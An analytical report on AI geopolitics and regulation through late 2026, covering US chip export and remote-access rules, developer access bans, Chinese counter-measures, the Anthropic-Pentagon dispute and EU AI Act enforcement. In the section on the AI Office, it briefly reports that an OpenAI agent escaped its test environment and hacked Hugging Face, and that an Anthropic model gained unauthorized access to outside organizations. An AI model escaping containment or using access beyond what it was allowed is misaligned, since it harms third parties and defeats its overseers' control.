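Under the headquarters rule, a supplier needs the same license to ship chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as to the parent in Beijing. After the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies began to doubt that the headquarters rule still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it still applied, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains. Data centers that had received such chips without a valid license could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

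Chinese companies could also rent chips. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecom company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for a data center whose customer was an AI company in Shanghai. The chips stayed in Indonesia, and the customer used them over the internet.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison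 Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 15,800:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

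Developers train leading models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so a Chinese company could stay below the threshold only with a fairly small project or service.

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 3,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. The Malaysian company would need an American license, even though the chips would not move and the original seller knew nothing of the plan. Splitting the chips between two linked data centers would not avoid the rule, because it counts them together. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

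The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts companies with American headquarters. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The United States has been less consistent about AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have required a license to export the parameters of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes this as a worldwide requirement, so it could have affected where an American developer placed its own servers. The requirement did not cover open-weight models. Industry and American allies protested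 against the Diffusion Rule as a whole, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model parameters.

The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable closed the two models to foreigners even though the general rule was not being enforced. Developers get much less warning of an order about one of their own models than of a computing threshold, which they can see coming and plan for.

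### Access bans that went beyond the law

OpenAI never listed mainland China among the places where it offered its services, but many Chinese developers reached its API through proxies. In June 2024 it told them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered discounts or free use to developers who switched to their models.

No general American rule barred OpenAI from selling ordinary access to its models in China. When it blocked access there, OpenAI said little more publicly than that it was enforcing its list of supported places. A few weeks earlier, it had reported that propaganda networks, some linked to China, were using its models. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its own cloud service, so the block did not end all access to them there.

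Anthropic already refused customers in China, but until September 2025 Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 5 September, it barred organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve, regardless of where the organizations operate. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

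American law had applied a similar test to chips since 2023, but not to chatbot access. Anthropic gave security reasons for going further. Chinese law can require companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary in Singapore might have to pass on what it learned from Claude. Chinese companies could also use Claude for military work or train competing models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

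Preventing distillation protects both Anthropic's business and American security, so the company's motives are hard to separate. But Anthropic lost revenue immediately, and its competitors could pick up any customers it turned away.

Anthropic's ban applies worldwide and treats customers differently depending on which bloc their owners belong to, so nobody can avoid it by moving a server or using a VPN. Enforcing it is harder than geoblocking because Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers. A joint investigation led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from leading American models. These bans also cover only models that the developer hosts, so anyone in China can download the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

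### China's counter-measures

China restricts foreign technology by limiting what domestic buyers can purchase. In May 2023, after a security review, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory-chip maker. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. These steps respond to a fear of foreign control, but they also give Chinese chipmakers customers.

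Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China can require permission from both the American and Chinese governments. In January 2026 the United States began to consider export licenses for the chips case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including that the exported chips' total processing performance cannot exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers. An outside laboratory must also test every shipment, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. Chinese customs officers reportedly turned the chips away at first, and Beijing later approved some purchases by large companies.

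China also controls technology exports. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added personalized recommendation technology to its list of exports that need a license. This gave Beijing a say in whether ByteDance could hand over TikTok's algorithm.

A company can still be subject to these controls after it moves abroad. Manus, which develops AI agents, was founded in China and had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. China's commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026, and the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April.

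The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has also considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Such a limit would resemble the American directive on Mythos and Fable.

### When obeying one government breaks the other's law

In most of these disputes, a company can obey both governments by giving up the business, though the cost may be enormous. No law requires Meta to own Manus or Nvidia to sell H200s.

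A company that drops a Chinese customer to comply with American law may break Chinese law. Under blocking rules issued in January 2021, China's commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with a foreign law that it considers an unjustified restriction on trade. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, prohibits carrying out or helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations, and lets them sue for their losses.

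The ministry first used the blocking rules in May 2026, over oil rather than AI. It ordered companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries. A bank serving one of those refineries could lose access to the dollar system if it kept the account, and could face penalties or a lawsuit in China if it closed the account because of the sanctions.

Nvidia faced a similar conflict over chips. When it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, Chinese regulators approved the purchase on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying China on fair terms. American export controls later prohibited many of those sales. In September 2025, the regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese competition law and the conditions of the approval, without saying how. That November, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies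 as part of a trade truce that did not resolve which law Nvidia should have obeyed.

The H200 export conditions could also conflict with Chinese law. An applicant for a license must give the American government a list of remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China and several other countries. Chinese law requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement authorities. If that law covers customer records requested for an export license, a Chinese cloud company might need the Chinese government's permission to provide the list.

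OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed to legal action in China than Nvidia, Apple or Microsoft because they sell little or nothing there. A Chinese court could order Anthropic to compensate a customer it had cut off, but the court would find few assets to seize. Anthropic could also argue that it was following its own policy rather than a foreign government's measure. A developer that has left a market therefore faces less legal risk when it refuses to serve that market's companies in other countries.

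### A home government punishes a usage limit

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic, an American developer, from part of the US market because of the company's safety policy. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Defense Department decided that its AI contracts should allow any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

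On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). The government had previously given that label only to companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said allowed all lawful uses while keeping limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted.

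The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, ruling on the designation under the first statute, found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* attributes the result to free speech, because the government had acted in response to Anthropic's public comments about safe uses of Claude.

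The second designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchases. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. The two courts gave different accounts of the government's motive, and Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the second designation.

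The appeals court treated Anthropic's safeguards as evidence of a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law defines this as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

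A military customer needs to know that its software will work in the middle of an operation, but the government could have met that need by buying a different model, as it did from OpenAI, without labeling Anthropic a security risk and barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the government nearly unlimited power over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Under the majority's reading, an openly declared limit can count against a developer as much as a hidden flaw, so any refusal that a developer trains into a model could become a reason to exclude it.

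On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018. The second designation remains in force until the full court acts.

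The financial damage may be limited. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as "relatively contained," according to MeriTalk. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic also maintained in March that the first statute could not affect contractors' work for other customers. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and accepted the loss of a customer, much as it had with Chinese-owned companies. A developer that depended more on military contracts might have changed its terms or trained a separate model for the Pentagon.

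### Trade that continues across the blocs

Chinese laboratories still use American chips, and the House Homeland Security Committee found, in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

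Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites a House committees' report that one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. They chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees admit that much of the use is hard to track.

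The committees worry that a company adopting a model also takes on "the influence of those who developed and trained it." The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rests on a similar concern, although Anthropic had published its limits, while the developer that worries the committees answers to Beijing. In both cases, American officials treat a developer's control over its model's behavior as a security problem for the customer.

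Open-weight models also limit how long an access ban can keep a capability from other countries. An American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to it, yet anyone can download its model. The committees add that users can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. The restrictions on Mythos may have given companies time to fix their software, but they did not keep comparable tools within one bloc.

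The evidence on chips is less direct because neither data centers nor their customers publish full lists. The Indonesian case is one documented example. The remote-access rule also suggests that renting chips abroad is common enough to worry US officials, since it gives existing data centers a deadline to obtain licenses. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements can be contested, so a Chinese laboratory that rented chips abroad did not necessarily break the law.

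The United States has a much better chance of stopping the trade in computing power than the trade in open models. A data center in Malaysia can disconnect a Chinese customer in February 2027 if it fails to get a license. Washington could order Airbnb to stop using its copies of Qwen, but regulators would have to find the other companies that run Chinese models under different names.

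## Whether EU rules stay strict, get enforced and are copied

Washington can pressure foreign companies through the chips they need. The EU must rely mostly on companies wanting to sell in Europe, and under Bradford's theory this works only if its rules are strict and it can punish companies that break them. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, added a new ban and began to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

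### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring, which were due to start six days later. Many articles from earlier in 2026 give the old start date.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After it |
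|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Start on 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products | Start on 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Equivalent rules, which the Commission must write into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Staff training | Companies must ensure that staff know enough about AI | Companies must support learning, with no set level |
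| Marking by generators already on the market | Starts on 2 August 2026 | Starts on 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for GPAI models | Apply since August 2025 | Same dates |

Some systems will escape the high-risk rules for longer than these dates suggest. If a company puts a hiring tool on the EU market in November 2027, the tool will be exempt until the company significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption is probably more useful to medical device makers, who may sell one design for years, than to software companies that update their products every few weeks.

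The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes an elevator run more efficiently no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people.

Developers of chatbots gained much less. Their GPAI duties stayed in place. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the European Commission office that supervises GPAI models, more power over products built on those models. It now supervises a chatbot even if one subsidiary trains the model and another sells the product. It can inspect such companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover. The preamble also states that the codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity," which supports Slaughter and May's cautious reading of what a developer gains by signing one.

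### The ban on nudification

The AI Act's new ban grew out of the scandal over Grok's edited photographs of real women and children. It covers realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. The consent rule does not apply to cartoons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

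A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from its general image generator without major technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

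Siegmann and Anderljung expected most bans to stay in Europe, but this ban lets a company keep selling its image generator there if it adds safeguards. If the company trains the model to refuse requests, those refusals would probably apply worldwide, but it could limit a filter to Europe.

### Industry and American pressure

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The late standards were a real problem because companies were supposed to use them to work out what the high-risk rules required, and in September 2026 Slaughter and May still found them "nowhere to be seen." The Commission originally wanted to link the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards, but negotiators chose fixed dates. The rules will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

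Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Companies had earlier lobbied over the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to The News International's *Tech giants push to dilute Europe’s AI Act*, some business leaders wanted the required summaries of training data to contain little detail, to protect trade secrets.

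In August 2025 President Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November his commerce secretary linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules, but the Commission had already published its proposal.

The content of the Omnibus suggests that European industry influenced it more than Washington did. The postponed rules would have burdened European banks, employers and manufacturers, while the GPAI duties, which fall mainly on American developers, kept their original start dates. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act at all.

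### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

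The office can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and it can fine a company just for refusing to provide information.

The EU AI Office has a small staff for enforcing the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people. Sixty outside experts advise the office and the national authorities, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

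Before August the office depended on companies' cooperation. In March, an official quoted in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that larger providers had hesitated to share information, even in the summary of training data that the Act already required.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports more than 30 recipients worldwide. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports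 that the Commission did not name the recipients, and that it left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked for more information because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

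It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act's GPAI duties apply to providers that put models on the EU market, so a company could argue that they do not yet cover a model it is still testing. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office would have little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

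The Act may also miss some capable models after release, because its main test for systemic risk is training computation. Slaughter and May note that a small "student" model distilled from a larger one can have many of the same abilities, yet under the Commission's guidelines the computation used to train the larger model does not count toward the student's total. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

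The AI Office does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't. The GDPR had been in force for almost eight months before the French regulator imposed the first large fine on an American technology company, €50 million against Google.

Enforcement of the nudification ban will be uneven at first. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it. Belgium's parliament had not scheduled a vote on the necessary law. National authorities have to pursue small nudification apps built on someone else's open-weight model, so the delay matters more for those apps than for Grok, which the AI Office supervises because it is part of X.

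### What it means when a company cites the Act

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published what looked like strong evidence of a Brussels effect, based on a study of 2,973 companies around the world. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the EU AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU.

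The last figure attracted the most attention, but it describes a small group:

*2,973 × 13% × 53% × 47% ≈ 96 companies, or about 3% of the sample*

About 34 companies in this group, or 35%, were American. The foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based" and found it concentrated where companies had the most commercial reason to follow the Act. Information technology companies made up nearly 40% of the citers outside the EU, and one in five American IT companies in the sample cited the Act. This fits Bradford's theory, since many of these companies sell in Europe.

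Hajdari's article says that organizations based outside the EU that cite the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But a foreign headquarters does not by itself exempt a company. Microsoft must follow the Act when it sells an AI system in Germany, and doing so there is ordinary compliance. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* similarly distinguishes EU laws that apply abroad by their own terms from other kinds of Brussels effect. To find a de facto Brussels effect, researchers would have to look at what Microsoft does for customers in countries where the Act does not apply.

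A citation also shows little about how a company will change its product. Suppose a Texas company that makes hiring software writes in its annual report that it is preparing for the AI Act. It might plan to change the software for everyone, change it only for European customers or stop selling in Europe. Each plan would count as one citation. The high-risk rules for hiring software had not taken effect, so the company might not have changed anything yet.

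The foundation's larger dataset, published with UNESCO, draws on public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Thomson Reuters adds that 72% of companies conducted no AI impact assessments. Some companies may do more than they disclose, but these figures give little reason to assume that a written framework changes how a system works.

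Companies outside the EU that cited the Act did better than European ones on basics such as board oversight and having an AI strategy. The reason may simply be that only large, well-staffed companies write about a foreign law.

There is less evidence about products. In Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real*, the data protection consultant Amy Worley says that the transparency notices the Act requires have already spread, though the article gives no count. If she is right, they have spread further than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. The best-documented cases are still the text watermarks, which Anthropic applied worldwide and OpenAI introduced first in the EU.

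### Laws that resemble the Act

Governments can spread EU rules by writing similar laws, whatever companies do. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, Anda Bologa argues that few have done so. South Korea and Brazil have come closest among the larger economies. The table compares the AI Act with South Korea's AI Basic Act and with the bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024, which had not become law by September 2026.

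| | EU AI Act | South Korea | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts systems by risk | Yes | Yes, with a "high-impact" class | Yes |
| Bans some uses | Yes, nine practices | No | Yes, for "excessive" risk |
| Check on riskier systems | Formal assessment before sale, which companies can often do themselves | Risk review, with optional outside certification | Impact assessment |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | R$50 million per violation |

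South Korea's AI law borrows the EU's language on risk and transparency but sets much smaller fines. The AI Act's largest fixed fine is more than 1,600 times South Korea's. When the Korean law took effect in January 2026, the government also promised at least a year without fines. Bologa somewhat overstates the other main difference, that Europe inspects systems heavily before launch and South Korea does not, because many European companies will be able to assess their own high-risk systems.

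Bologa gives several reasons why governments hesitate to copy the Act. It combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even European lawyers find it hard to follow. The EU also legislated before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Companies have to pay for documents and assessments before they sell anything, while Britain and Japan let them launch first and fix problems later.

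Evidence from other countries gives this argument mixed support. Canada's similar bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Switzerland chose targeted changes to existing laws. Peru has passed laws that echo the Act, but analysts doubt it can enforce them. Norway is adopting the Act itself, though as a member of the EU's single market it has much less choice than Brazil. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk, and Privacy Laws & Business counts Chile among the countries imitating the Act.

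Slaughter and May call the overall picture "mixed." They also mention American state laws on AI content and New York's rules on hiring software, but similar rules can have separate origins. New York City passed its hiring law in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act.

Those who see wider influence put less weight on copying. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* gives largely Bradford's reasons for predicting that the Act could become a global benchmark. It does not test the prediction and concedes that "influence is not the same as impact." *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

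Even a weak imitation of EU rules could encourage developers to use one version across countries. South Korea requires companies to tell users about AI and to label some of its output, so a company that has built these features for Europe can reuse much of the work there. Each country with a compatible rule also shrinks the market in which a laxer version would be legal, which reduces the profit from offering one. If a feature already exists, a small Korean fine may be enough to persuade a company to use it there.

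How long a country keeps rules copied from the EU depends partly on why it copied them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank critical of EU digital rules, argues that these rules spread more through economic and political leverage than through shared values. If so, a government that copied the Act to protect its trade with Europe might abandon its version under stronger pressure from the United States.

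### Whether governments compete by loosening rules

Some observers see the Omnibus as part of a race in which governments weaken AI rules to attract investment. The best evidence for this view is the timing. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Later that year Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination, and the EU proposed to postpone its high-risk rules. The Omnibus gives competitiveness and innovation as reasons for making compliance easier.

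However, governments can loosen rules at the same time without responding to one another. The EU was also dealing with missing standards, and Colorado faced objections from its own businesses. None of these cases clearly shows a government relaxing a workable rule because companies were moving to a country without it, which would be stronger evidence of a race.

Governments have also tightened rules in the same period. The law that delayed the EU's high-risk rules also banned nudification and gave the AI Office more power. China made labels on AI content compulsory in September 2025, and three American states have passed laws on the most capable models. In September 2026 two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would allow penalties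 of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a year-long violation. The bill has not passed, so it is evidence only of political demand for stricter rules.

Whether governments tighten or loosen AI rules seems to depend on the harm. They have delayed or softened broad rules on everyday uses such as hiring, where the costs fall on many ordinary businesses. But they have added rules on sexual deepfakes, which few companies openly defend, and on models that could cause a catastrophe.

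Some developers now want stricter testing of the most capable models than the EU requires. According to Slaughter and May, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for outside testing before release, whereas the AI Act mostly leaves testing to the developer. If the United States made such tests compulsory, its rule would be stricter than the EU's, and European users could end up with safeguards designed to pass an American test.

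## Whether standards for catastrophic risk are splitting

Governments have more reason to agree about catastrophic risks than about hiring software or political content, since no government wants a chatbot to help someone start a pandemic. Western and Chinese documents on these risks list many of the same dangers. They differ much more on which models they cover, who checks a developer's tests, and what happens to a developer that does not follow the documents.

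### Three Western texts, duty by duty

The EU's most detailed rules on catastrophic risk are in the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on these texts and on CSIS's comparison.

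| Duty | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; large-scale manipulation | The same, without manipulation | As in California |
| Models covered | Trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California |
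| Thresholds | Developer sets measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | Developer publishes its own thresholds | As in California |
| Testing | Before release and throughout the model's life | Developer publishes its methods and a summary of results | As in California |
| Unacceptable risk | Developer may not proceed | No ban on release | No ban on release |
| Outside review | Required, with two exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | As in California |
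| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Binding; penalties of up to $1 million | Binding; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

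The two states count an event as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts smaller harms. Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, and the attack kills one patient and causes $20 million in damage. The EU code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. In California the developer would probably not have to report the attack unless, for instance, the attacker had also stolen the model's parameters.

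The American computing threshold appears to cover far fewer models than the European one. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, from OpenAI and xAI, and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. But leading developers rarely publish how much computing their models used, so the American laws may cover more companies than the count suggests. Anthropic had none of the three models, yet it published a compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025.

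The American laws are less equipped than the EU's to deal with a small but dangerous model. The EU's AI Office can decide to apply its strictest rules to such a model. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left the issue to later legislation.

The EU code's strictest provision lets a developer go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests. Otherwise the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary keep the model off the market or recall it.

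Even in Europe, developers write the criteria. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office enforces the rules using developers' definitions, which it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Two companies may disagree about what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing, and neither has to disclose that it made a choice. Lena proposes a public list of these choices, which would let outsiders compare developers without requiring them all to choose the same way.

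Outside review was the most disputed duty in both Europe and the United States. The final EU code requires independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Developers must also give some outside researchers free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days. AI companies objected that this went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting group, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework." Illinois made outside evaluation a firm obligation, so it may now be stricter than the EU on this duty.

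The texts also differ on who can read the results. The AI Office receives a developer's framework and a report on each model, largely unredacted, but the public may see only summaries. California relies more on publication. Its rules also cover models that a company uses only in-house. According to CalMatters, developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The EU code also calls for risk assessment during development, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is not yet on the market.

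When a company publishes its safety framework, outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises, and SB 53 makes those promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. California's attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and could act on such a complaint. But a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse.

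Despite these differences, a developer can comply with all the Western rules using a single model. It can test for manipulation, hire outside evaluators, publish its framework and report every incident by the earliest deadline. Doing all of this costs more than obeying one law.

### Who signed the EU code

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters of the code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The total overstates support for the safety chapter, because it applies only to companies with the most advanced models. The experts who drafted it assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers.

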